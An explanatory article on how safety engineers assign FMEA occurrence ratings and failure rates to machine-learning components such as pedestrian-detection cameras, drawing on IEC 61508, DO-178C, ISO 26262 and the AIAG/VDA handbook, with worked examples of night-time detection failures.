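# Assigning occurrence ratings and failure rates to machine-learning errors

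## What an occurrence figure means and why trained models do not fit it

In safety analysis, engineers estimate how a product could harm someone, and how often, before it goes into use. They express "how often" as an occurrence figure, which may be a score on a scale, a probability or a rate. They have established ways of obtaining this figure for a relay or a brake valve, and an established reason for not giving one to ordinary software. Neither practice suits machine-learning components well, which now detect pedestrians for cars, read road signs and mark lesions in medical scans.

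### One row of an FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team uses a worksheet to list a system's functions, the ways each function could fail (the failure modes), the causes of each failure, and its effects on the part and the surrounding system. In the procedure described in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025), the team then gives each row three scores: severity for the effect, occurrence for the likelihood of the failure, and detection for the difficulty of finding the failure or its cause.

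Take a car in which a camera and a learned model look for pedestrians and report them to the brake controller. One row of its worksheet might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report every pedestrian in the car's path |
| Failure mode | The camera system does not report a pedestrian who is there |
| Cause | Few training images showed pedestrians against a low sun |
| Effect | The controller has nothing to brake for and the car hits the pedestrian |
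| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | ? |
| Detection | 4 |

The severity score is easy to assign. The German car industry's association (VDA) and its American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), wrote a joint FMEA handbook. The draft scales in VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018) reserve a severity score of 10 for effects on safe operation or on the health of people, including pedestrians. The detection score is manageable too. It rates tests before release, not whether the car detects its own error on the road. A 4 means that a proven test procedure is being applied to a new kind of use.

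The occurrence score can greatly change a failure's priority. The older practice multiplies the severity, occurrence and detection scores into a risk priority number. With severity at 10 and detection at 4, that number ranges from 40 to 400 depending on occurrence. The joint handbook replaces the number with a lookup table of action priorities, but the priority still depends on occurrence. In the draft table, a severity of 9 or 10 with an occurrence of 6 or more gives high priority whatever the detection score. The team must then improve its controls or justify in writing why the present ones are adequate.

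Occurrence scores measure different things in different schemes. The AIAG and VDA scale is based largely on experience with the product and the strength of its prevention controls. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) ties the score to frequencies, from under 0.01% for "failure unlikely" to over 5% for "failures inevitable", but acknowledges that the ratings are subjective because reliable data are often missing. Teams have applied FMEA to learned components despite this lack of data. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), for instance, uses it to rank sign misreadings by risk, such as mistaking a 60 km/h limit for 120.

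### Failures from wear and failures from design

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, and several industries base their own standards on it. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

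The 2010 edition divides failures of a safety-related system into two classes. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". That cause can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes both definitions and cautions that "random" here means that the equipment breaks, and does not have its statistical meaning.

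According to the notes, hardware can have a failure rate because its components degrade by many mechanisms and at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances spread their lifetimes further. Nobody can predict the hour at which one camera's image sensor will fail, but across many cameras the failures arrive at a predictable rate. If 1,000 sensors run for 1,000 hours each and two fail, the estimated rate is two failures per million hours. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, add that the rate is constant only during a component's useful life, when ageing hardly matters, and changes during burn-in and wear-out.

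Suppose that a programmer on the same project entered a braking distance in feet where the software expects metres. Every car with that software will brake wrongly whenever it uses the figure. Replacing the computer but keeping the program does not fix the fault, and an engineer can reproduce the failure at will by recreating its cause. According to the standard's note, the rate of such failures is difficult to quantify accurately because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The number of unit mistakes left in a program depends on what its developers overlooked, and 1,000 computers running the same code on a test bench would all contain the same mistakes.

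Standards therefore require a level of work instead of a rate. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on aircraft systems from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains why. Exhaustive tests and direct inspection could once find the design errors in simple systems. A complex system has too many states to test, so the applicant relies on development assurance, a set of planned activities that check the requirements, design and implementation and correct the errors found. These activities must be more rigorous when a malfunction could do more harm. Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that the prevailing guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The severity of a malfunction thus determines both the maximum failure probability for the hardware and the development assurance level for the hardware and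 software.

### Per demand and per hour

Numerical targets take two forms. The failure probability per demand is the chance that a function fails any one time it is needed. The failure rate per hour is the expected number of failures in an hour of operation. Engineers use the probability per demand for functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, which may stand idle for years, and the hourly rate for functions that run continuously, such as flight controls.

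IEC 61508 defines a function as operating in "low demand mode" if demands on it occur no more than about once a year and no more than twice as often as its periodic tests. The standard sets its targets as four safety integrity levels (SIL), with SIL 4 the strictest. The bands below come from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
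|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in ten will fail about once in ten years, or a little over 10⁻⁵ times an hour. This conversion requires knowing the number of demands per hour, which is also a difficulty with cameras.

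Civil aviation uses hours throughout and sets the target by severity. The term for such a target is a quantitative safety objective: the highest average probability allowed for a given failure condition. The FAA's objectives are these:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) |
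| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

"Average" here means the predicted number of times the condition will occur over the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA requires no calculation for minor conditions. For catastrophic conditions, the applicant must show both a low enough average and that no single failure can cause the condition.

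### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, often millions or billions. A learning algorithm adjusts those values until the formula's answers on a set of labelled examples come close to the labels. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) stresses that the fit is rarely perfect, and that even a perfect fit to the training examples would guarantee nothing about performance on new images. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples from training and measure the share that the model gets wrong, which is called its test error.

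Some of that error will remain in the finished product, and it matches neither of the failures described above. The values in the formula do not wear out. The memory chip that stores them may, but that is an ordinary hardware failure. There is usually no wrong line of code that a more careful review would have caught. According to the National Academies, the data stand in for the specification of a learned component. The data are always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

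*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) therefore distinguishes these errors from faults. In Burton's account, the model has an insufficiency, perhaps because it had too little training data for some conditions, and a triggering condition in the scene exposes it. In the worksheet row above, the low sun is the triggering condition, and the camera system misses the pedestrian even though everything works as built.

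How often that happens depends on what the camera sees. A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it encounters in use. A test set with as many night images as day images has a different profile from a fleet that seldom drives after dark, and the same model can have a different error rate on each. Any such difference between the test data and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients are mostly military veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to reduce mistakes on common cases even when that means more mistakes on rare ones, so the error rate rises when the rare cases become common. Gaps in the training data can also raise the error rate, as can training on simulated scenes that differ from real roads.

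The third edition of IEC 61508 will address part of this. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three "technology classes" by how far existing safety methods can be applied to it. The standard will apply to class I without additions, and to class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III is mentioned only in a note that allows integrity levels for the hardware that runs the software.

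### Thirty-six wrong images an hour

Suppose that the pedestrian camera delivers 10 images a second and that its model has a test error of 0.1%, so that it gets 999 images in 1,000 right. An hour holds 3,600 seconds and therefore 36,000 images. If the test error holds on the road, the model gets

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 images wrong in every hour.

A SIL 2 function must stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, and the two figures differ by a factor of 36 million. The National Academies similarly compare a 5% error rate, which counts as excellent on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems achieve. They consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. They may well be right, but the comparison can't establish this because it sets a share of misclassified photographs against a rate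 of failures.

Getting one image wrong seldom makes the whole function fail, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later and most systems combine several before they act. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. It looks at 12 successive results from the model and confirms a sign once enough of them contain one, so the pilots can still be warned if the model misses the sign once. Burton argues that a safety requirement for pedestrian detection should state how many misclassifications in a row the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

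The timing of the errors therefore matters as much as their number. An hour with 36 wrong images may do no harm if they are scattered singly, but the same 36 in a row last 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres.

Many of the 36 images may show an empty road where the model mistook a post for a person, or a pedestrian too far away to be in danger. The test error includes each of these as one mistake, the same as a missed child on a crossing. The hourly target covers only dangerous failures of the whole function, measured over all its time in service, including long stretches with nobody near the car.

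An FMEA team that overlooks the unit can assign a badly wrong occurrence rating. The most favourable band of the medical scale covers rates under 0.01%. If the team applied that band per image, this camera could make up to 3.6 errors an hour and its failures would still be rated "unlikely".

Converting errors per image to failures per hour therefore requires knowing the operational profile and how errors cluster, and the test error includes neither. There is also a more basic disagreement about whether learned errors have a rate at all. A model that no longer learns gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Some safety engineers therefore consider its errors systematic in the sense of IEC 61508, which would mean that their rate cannot be accurately estimated and that assurance must rest on rigorous development alone. Others reply that the images arrive by chance, so even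 a fixed model has a probability of failure. Pai expects aviation rules to require both a development assurance level and a quantitative safety objective for learned components. Applicants would then have to decide whether a learned error has a rate and, if it does, what evidence could establish that rate for the conditions in which the system will operate.

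## The view that learned errors are systematic and have no rate

Developers freeze a model when they stop training it and fix its values. If the pedestrian camera then misses a man in a grey coat against a low sun, it will miss him again whenever it receives exactly the same pixels, and so will the camera in every other car that runs the same model.

Such an error fits the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure. Its cause may be a shortage of low-sun images in training, and changing the design here means collecting more images and retraining. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) quotes Bruce Hunter drawing this parallel. Hunter named the learning process, the environment and the data as the deterministic causes, but thought it too early to dismiss the failures as just systematic.

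A practical argument also supports this view. Suppose the model gets 0.1% of all images wrong but 60% of those with a low sun. A driver heading west at sunset faces an error rate far above the average, yet the team could leave the weakness alone because the average gave it a favourable occurrence rating. Engineers who attribute the low-sun errors to a design fault will look for the gap in the training data and try to close it.

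Replying to Hunter, Ladkin questioned whether the errors are deterministic. A neural network performs a vast number of calculations with rounded numbers, and Ladkin doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding. The rounding may well be hard to analyze, but that does little to weaken the premise that the errors are deterministic, because a processor that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time. Chips that work in parallel may change the order, which can make the model misclassify an image it was already close to misclassifying, but engineers can keep the order constant.

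Even people working on the same aviation standard describe AI systems differently. EUROCAE, a European standards body, writes on the web page of its AI working group, *WG-114*, that such systems have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Their description is more accurate for a frozen model.

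### Rigour in place of a rate

Aviation authorities use DO-178C to approve airborne software. It sets out the work required at each development assurance level, with A the strictest. At level C, the developer's tests must execute every statement in the code. At level B, the tests must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

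None of this work produces a probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes DO-178C's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the methods available when the committee wrote it "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

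ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, follows the same principle with its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), which run from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers derive the level from how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could avoid it. They do not consider how often the software fails. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the level as the degree of rigour required. For example, the standard makes no recommendation for or against an independent parallel channel at ASIL A and B, recommends one at C and highly recommends one at D. The software part of the standard lists 75 such techniques.

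### Assuming that medical software will fail

Medical device makers face the same gap in knowledge and by convention assume that the software will fail. Their software development standard, IEC 62304, assigns software to class A, B or C according to the harm it could contribute to. When a hazard could arise from a software failure, the 2006 edition requires manufacturers to assume a 100% probability of that failure. The 2015 amendment keeps the assumption, written as a probability of 1, and allows manufacturers to count only protective measures outside the software system when they set the class.

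Assuming the worst directs attention to those outside measures. Suppose a program marks lesions on scans, and a radiologist then reads every scan, noticing all the marked lesions but overlooking one in ten of the unmarked ones. If the program's failure probability is set at 1, the estimated share of lesions that go unnoticed is 1 × 0.1 = 10%. If tests show that the program misses 2% of lesions, the estimate is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2%, one-fiftieth of the worst-case figure.

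The convention is conservative, but it assigns the same figure to a program that misses 2% of lesions and one that misses 20%. It would also make the occurrence column of an FMEA useless, because the low-sun row would score 10 both before and after the team added low-sun images to the training set.

### The attack on software reliability statistics

In a 2020 mailing list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, Nick Tudor called it "a nonsense to accept software has a 'reliability'" and preferred to give a reason why the software should be trusted. His 2022 paper with Dewi Daniels, in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out the argument in full.

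Its target is the practice of treating runs of a program like tosses of a coin, which statisticians call a Bernoulli process. The practice assumes that each run either succeeds or fails and that the probability of success is the same on every run. Daniels and Tudor accept the first assumption but call the second unwarranted in most cases, for several reasons:

- **Programs have memory.** A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Its perfect record gives no warning.
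- **The environment changes.** A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. It would have failed the next day.
- **Defects cluster.** In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defect. An engineer who finds one defect in a component should therefore expect more there.
- **Many short runs do not equal one long run.** A million copies running for an hour each add up to a million hours, but they provide no evidence that any copy will survive its second hour.

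Daniels and Tudor propose replacing statistics with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements, supported by testing and simulation. They cite a 2018 trial at Warwick University's manufacturing group on automotive functions containing 48 planted errors. Human review, an existing checking tool and a formal tool each found all 48. The formal tool, which came from Tudor's own company, also found an unplanted error and took much less time. They also say that in the nearly 30 years DO-178C and its predecessor had been in use, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly.

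Two replies appeared in the same journal within months. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) agree that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service, but they reject the wider attack on statistics. They regard testing date-dependent software without sampling the dates on which it will run as a textbook mistake that gives no reason to abandon statistics. They consider the coin-toss assumptions plausible for a nuclear reactor's protection system, which may face demands a year apart. The software-based protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini add that an appeal to 30 years of safe flying is itself a loosely stated statistical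 argument.

*Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) concentrates on the counter. An engineer must first define what counts as one trial, including the program's starting state. If the program's memory is cleared before each trial, earlier runs cannot affect later ones. The counter does not meet this condition, so in Ladkin's view it shows only that users must respect the method's conditions.

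The replies are more convincing on the general argument. Daniels and Tudor allow that the coin-toss model may suit a simple software interlock with no memory, and a frozen model that judges each image separately has no memory either. Their counterexample therefore does not apply to the pedestrian model, although it could apply to the surrounding software that follows a person from one image to the next. The leap-day example is a more serious problem for learned components, because a good result on a test set with no low-sun images is not evidence of how the model performs at sunset.

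### The aviation committee's dispute

The same disagreement has arisen over the aviation standard for machine learning, which SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 are drafting jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told the safety mailing list that the committee was discussing whether a learned model has failure modes or a failure rate. Pai called the topic controversial and saw the same split as over conventional software. The European regulator EASA had accepted both concepts for learned models, which Pai thought contradicted its position on software.

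Whether learned errors have a rate affects how engineers calculate safety. They estimate the probability of an aircraft-level failure by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. They can include a camera's failure rate in that calculation. If the learned model has no rate, they leave its errors out and must rely on how rigorously the model was developed.

The draft has taken longer than planned. EUROCAE opened it for public comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Publication was then planned for June 2026, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's *FAA AI/ML Technical Exchange Meeting* (2025). In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

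Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the standard will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on initial guidance for A and B. Level C generally corresponds to major failure conditions and level D to minor ones, so the first edition will not cover functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

They also report an objection from the FAA, which worries that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for several measurable characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them. These include the expected error (a statistical measurement of the model's error in prediction) and the confidence in its output. The FAA thus wants statistical evidence about the finished model, although it relies on development assurance for complex conventional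 systems.

Regulators can approve a neural network without deciding whether it has a failure rate if its failure conditions are minor, because those need no probability calculation. In one such approval, Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on a way to show compliance for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The company deliberately chose a level D function, with the pilot always in the loop. The evidence included the training data and process as well as test results.

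### The international documents on AI and functional safety

Outside aviation, the main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a non-binding technical report published in January 2024. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises its description of how an AI system is built. In the report, a model contains knowledge about the application, and a conventional algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. Engineers can often handle the algorithm with the existing methods of IEC 61508. Ladkin compares this with a NASA F-15 in which a neural network was part of the aircraft's controller and its output led to movements of the control surfaces. A wrong command could cause harm directly, so existing software methods would not be enough.

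Ladkin's paper does not settle whether learned errors have a rate. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508's techniques cannot handle software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and that statistical evaluation would be possible in theory but remains controversial for safety-related software. The paper's most useful contribution here is its distinction between precise and vague domains. Arithmetic is precise because its questions have definite answers. Deciding whether a medical scan looks normal is vague, and Ladkin says that a model's accuracy on such a task has to be established from experience and from agreement with expert judgements and outcomes. Accuracy can therefore be measured, though Ladkin leaves open how to turn it into risk.

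ISO/IEC TS 22440 will turn the guidance in TR 5469 into requirements. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) gave 2026 as the planned publication date. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The German standards body DIN describes the scope of Part 1 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as covering processes, methods, techniques and architectures for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The scope does not mention failure rates or the division between random and systematic failures.

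ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's document on AI in road vehicles, is more explicit. Its scope is undesired behaviour due to "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" (ISO, 2024). A learned model's wrong answers can therefore be classed as output insufficiencies, a category that would be unnecessary if every such answer were a systematic error.

### Every step followed and still wrong

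In rigorous development, reviewers compare the code with the specified requirements, and testers compare the software's behaviour with them. The accidents that Daniels and Tudor discuss show that these comparisons can miss errors in the requirements themselves. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its braking aids had deployed late because the software correctly implemented a requirement that allowed them only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight.

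With a learned component, that limit affects the whole function. Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Engineers can write down parts of it, such as that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, and use them to reject some false detections. For the rest, they have only the training examples, which are incomplete.

Some of the checks are also of little use for trained networks. Of the 75 techniques in ISO 26262, 34 apply to individual software units, and Salay and colleagues found that some of these make sense only for code, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can reach 100% coverage in the DO-178C coverage tests, because every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree.

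Suppose the pedestrian team follows every step proposed for learned components, then tests the frozen model on 100,000 new images. At a test error of 0.1%, the model gets 100 wrong. The team knows which images these are and can reproduce each failure. A conventional software team with 100 reproducible failures would be expected to correct them or justify leaving them in. The pedestrian team can add the images to the training set and retrain, but Salay and colleagues warn that retraining may produce a quite different model, even on the same data. The new model may get most of the 100 right and fail on other images. The team also needs new test images, because the old failures are now part of the training data.

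Defenders of the view could answer that the process should include a limit on such errors. EASA's definition of learning assurance, its version of development assurance for trained models, comes close to this by requiring developers to correct errors in the learning process until the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". But to complete a process that includes a performance level, developers have to measure how often the model is wrong.

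The determinism argument is right about what causes learned errors and how to reduce them, but it does not establish that they have no rate. IEC 61508 makes the weaker claim that the rate of systematic failures is difficult to quantify, and it recommends probabilistic testing of software. Developers usually have no estimate of the faults they have missed in conventional code, but they do have a measured error for a trained model before release, though it may not hold on the road. That an error is systematic is therefore a poor reason to leave the occurrence column blank, and completing the development process does not justify entering a 1.

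## Rating occurrence by the strength of prevention controls

Since its first edition in June 2019, the AIAG and VDA handbook has let an FMEA team rate occurrence without measuring a failure rate. The team instead judges its experience with the product and the effectiveness of its prevention controls. Levinson (2020), in *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance*, welcomed this qualitative approach because it overcame a major drawback of the older method. A team can use this approach for a trained model even if the team accepts the case against software failure rates.

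### The criteria for 10 and 1

VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a set of non-binding slides on the draft handbook, gives the criteria for the two ends of the design scale:

| | Score of 10 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated occurrence | Extremely high, or impossible to determine yet, or no prevention controls | Virtually ruled out by prevention controls and a history of failure-free series production |
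| Product experience | First use of a new technology anywhere, without operating experience or under uncontrolled conditions; or conditions of use that vary widely and defy reliable prediction | The same mature design in the same application and conditions, with tests or long failure-free production behind it |
| Prevention controls | No standards or established best practices; analysis cannot predict performance in the field | Proven conformity to standards and best practices that effectively prevent the failure; analysis shows with high confidence that it cannot occur |

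For the scores in between, the team judges where its evidence falls between the first column and the second. People find this harder than rating detection. After training sessions on the draft in 2017, 31 of 49 responses described the occurrence chart as clear, compared with 36 of 48 for the detection chart.

A later correction to the handbook matters for trained models because it lets product validation, meaning tests of the finished product, lower any occurrence score (AIAG, 2020). A note to the 2019 table had limited this to scores of 7 to 10. The note does not specify how much testing is needed to lower a score by one point. The same list of corrections deleted an alternative occurrence table that used time-based failure predictions.

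### Why a first model scores 10

Under the draft criteria, a company's first pedestrian detection model would get an occurrence rating of 10 because the car will drive on public roads, in uncontrolled weather and traffic, among pedestrians whose clothing and behaviour nobody can list in advance. The rating would apply even though other companies have used neural networks for this task for years and standards documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 now exist.

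A strict reader would also give the company's fifth model a 10, because public roads remain just as varied. The company could make the conditions more predictable by restricting the system's use, for example to a shuttle on one mapped route. Otherwise, every row about the model could receive a 10, whether the cause is low sun, darkness or an unusual costume. The occurrence column would then not help the company choose which weakness to work on first.

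An occurrence rating of 10 can mean either that the failure is known to be very common or that nobody knows how common it is. The team should improve the model in the first case and start by measuring the failure rate in the second.

Other schemes give lower occurrence scores when information is missing. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* gives the example of a model that marks lesions on scans and whose robustness is unknown. The paper assumes that the model is unreliable and scores the failure 8 for severity and 10 for detection, but only 3 for occurrence, because occurrence might still be limited. Under the AIAG and VDA draft, an occurrence that the team cannot determine scores 10. An occurrence score is therefore hard to interpret without the scale it came from.

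### Pedestrians missed at night

In a new row for the pedestrian camera, the failure mode is that the system does not report a pedestrian at night, and the cause is that the training data contain few night scenes. Severity is 10, as before. Detection is 7, which in the corrected handbook means a new and unproven test method, planned early enough that the company can still modify its production tools.

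Suppose also that the company has limited the system to mapped roads in one region, so the conditions are reasonably predictable. The team then introduces three prevention controls, followed by a validation programme. The scores below are illustrative judgements.

| Stage | Occurrence | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls for night scenes | 10 | 700 | High |
| Data coverage targets | 8 | 560 | High |
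| Augmentation added | 7 | 490 | High |
| Label audits added | 6 | 420 | High |
| Supervised night driving completed | 5 | 350 | High |

**Data coverage targets** set a minimum number of labelled pedestrians for each kind of night scene. Two levels of street lighting, two shades of clothing, three distances and two kinds of weather give 24 combinations, so a target of 2,000 pedestrians for each requires 48,000. The counts alone don't justify a lower occurrence rating, because 2,000 consecutive images of the same pedestrian would meet a target. The team should also show that the images come from many separate drives and that the retrained model misses fewer pedestrians in night recordings held out of training.

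**Augmentation** means altering existing training images to create new ones, here by darkening daytime scenes and adding headlight glare. To justify another point, the team could train the model with and without the altered images and compare the results on real night recordings. A test on artificially darkened images would show only that the model had learned to handle the darkening.

In a **label audit**, a second annotator checks a sample of the night images. Annotators tend to overlook the pedestrians who are hardest to see, and each unlabelled pedestrian trains the model to treat a person in the dark as background. If annotators find 80 unlabelled pedestrians in a first audit of 1,000 images and five in an audit after correction, that is good evidence that the labels have improved, but the team still has to retrain the model and show that it misses fewer people.

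The audit also tests whether the team has identified the right cause. In *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a discussion hosted by the self-driving truck developer Torc, one speaker cautioned that improving the training data might not be the right remedy. The team may have the right images but with systematic annotation errors, which collecting more images would repeat.

**Supervised night driving** is product validation, which can lower the score under the corrected note. If the team retrains the model afterwards, the drives are weaker evidence about the released version, and that version hardly counts as the "identical mature design" that the draft requires for a score of 1.

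A team should avoid crediting one test twice. If it lowers the occurrence score because of a night test's result and then lowers the detection score because the same test exists, a single piece of evidence makes the row look better on both scores.

The risk priority number falls by half in this example, but the action priority does not change. At this severity, an occurrence of 6 or more always means high priority, and the draft table extends this to 4 or 5 if detection is 7 or worse. AIAG and VDA (2019) explain that the table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. They criticise the old risk priority number because very different rows can share the same value. For example, severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 4 give 80, and so do severity 2, occurrence 10 and detection 4.

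The controls would change the priority of a less serious failure. At a severity of 5 to 8 and a detection of 4, an occurrence of 5 gives medium priority. For the night row, the team must still improve or justify the controls, however many of the steps above it has completed. This seems right for a failure that can kill someone, but it also means that the occurrence score did not affect what the team has to do.

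### Why a 2% test error does not fit the older bands

Before the joint handbook, many suppliers used the fourth edition of AIAG's own FMEA manual, from 2008. Its design table assigns each score a failure rate per thousand items or vehicles over their design life. A cause that affects 100 or more vehicles in a thousand scores 10, one that affects 20 in a thousand scores 8, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 scores 4.

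A team might read a 2% test error as 20 in a thousand and enter an occurrence rating of 8. Quality Digest similarly advises manufacturers of medical AI to base occurrence on validation data and to treat 94% accuracy as a failure rate of about 6%. If the model makes one prediction per patient, that is a reasonable first estimate of failures per patient. It does not estimate how many devices will fail during their service lives, because one device may examine thousands of patients.

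For the camera, suppose that the 2% refers to whole encounters, so that the system fails to report one in 50 of the pedestrians it meets at night. Suppose also that each car has 100 such encounters in its life and that the misses are independent of each other. The probability that a car misses at least one pedestrian is then

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

About 870 cars in a thousand would have the failure, far above the threshold for an occurrence rating of 10. For the rating of 8, the system could miss only about one pedestrian in 5,000 (0.02%), and for a 4, only about one in a million.

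The 2% can also overstate how often the system misses pedestrians. If the figure refers to single images, the system may miss far fewer than one pedestrian in 50, because it combines several images before it reports.

### Frequency during operation

The joint handbook has a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), for failures that occur while the customer is using the car. It replaces occurrence with a frequency score, which rates how often the cause will arise in the relevant operating situations during the vehicle's design life. The draft criteria are:

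| Frequency score | How often the cause arises in the field |
|---|---|
| 10 | Unknown, or known to be unacceptably high |
| 9 | Likely to occur |
| 8 | Possibly often |
| 7 | Possibly frequently |
| 6 | Possibly somewhat frequently |
| 5 | Possibly occasionally |
| 4 | Possibly rarely |
| 3 | Predicted in isolated cases |
| 2 | Predicted to be significantly below the acceptance level, though isolated cases remain possible |
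| 1 | Impossible, or predicted to be significantly below the acceptance level, with a rationale available |

This is closer to a rate than the design table is, but the wording is so loose that two engineers could easily disagree about whether "often" is more than "frequently". The lowest scores are more demanding, because a team can't predict that a cause will stay below an acceptance level unless it has set that level and has an estimate to compare with it.

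A learned error also fits badly with the idea of a cause that arises in the field, such as a wire breaking in one car. The shortage of night scenes is present in every car from the day of release, so its frequency would be meaningless if taken literally. The team can get a usable score by rating the event that exposes the weakness, in which a car meets a pedestrian at night and the model does not recognise them. It then has to estimate how often cars meet pedestrians at night and what share of them the model misses.

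FMEA-MSR combines frequency with a monitoring score, which rates whether the car or driver detects the problem and responds in time. If the camera is the only sensor, nothing in the car detects a missed pedestrian, and monitoring scores 10. A radar that reveals the miss under most operating conditions could lower the score to 4. The response must also come within the fault tolerant time interval, which AIAG's corrections define as the shortest time the malfunction can last before a hazardous event. A radar warning that comes too late for the car to stop would leave the score at 10.

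For a severity of 10, the draft gives high priority in these cases:

| Monitoring score | Frequency scores with high priority |
|---|---|
| 4 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 4 to 10 |
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

With the radar rated 4, the night row avoids high priority only if its frequency rating is 2 or less. Even a prediction of isolated cases would make it high priority. Better monitoring raises the limit by only a point or two.

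SAE International (2021) drew on the 2019 handbook to add frequency and monitoring criteria to its FMEA standard, J1739. The current version, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Including Design FMEA* (SAE International, 2026), has the status "stabilized" and was last revised in January 2021. Teams working on learned components therefore have the same general criteria as other teams.

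### An FMEA of the training process

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues take a different approach to rating a model in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. Their method, presented in 2025, analyses the work that produces the model as if it were a manufacturing process. It divides that work into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the field, and lists ways each step can go wrong. A template then pairs each cause of failure with a best practice that could reduce it.

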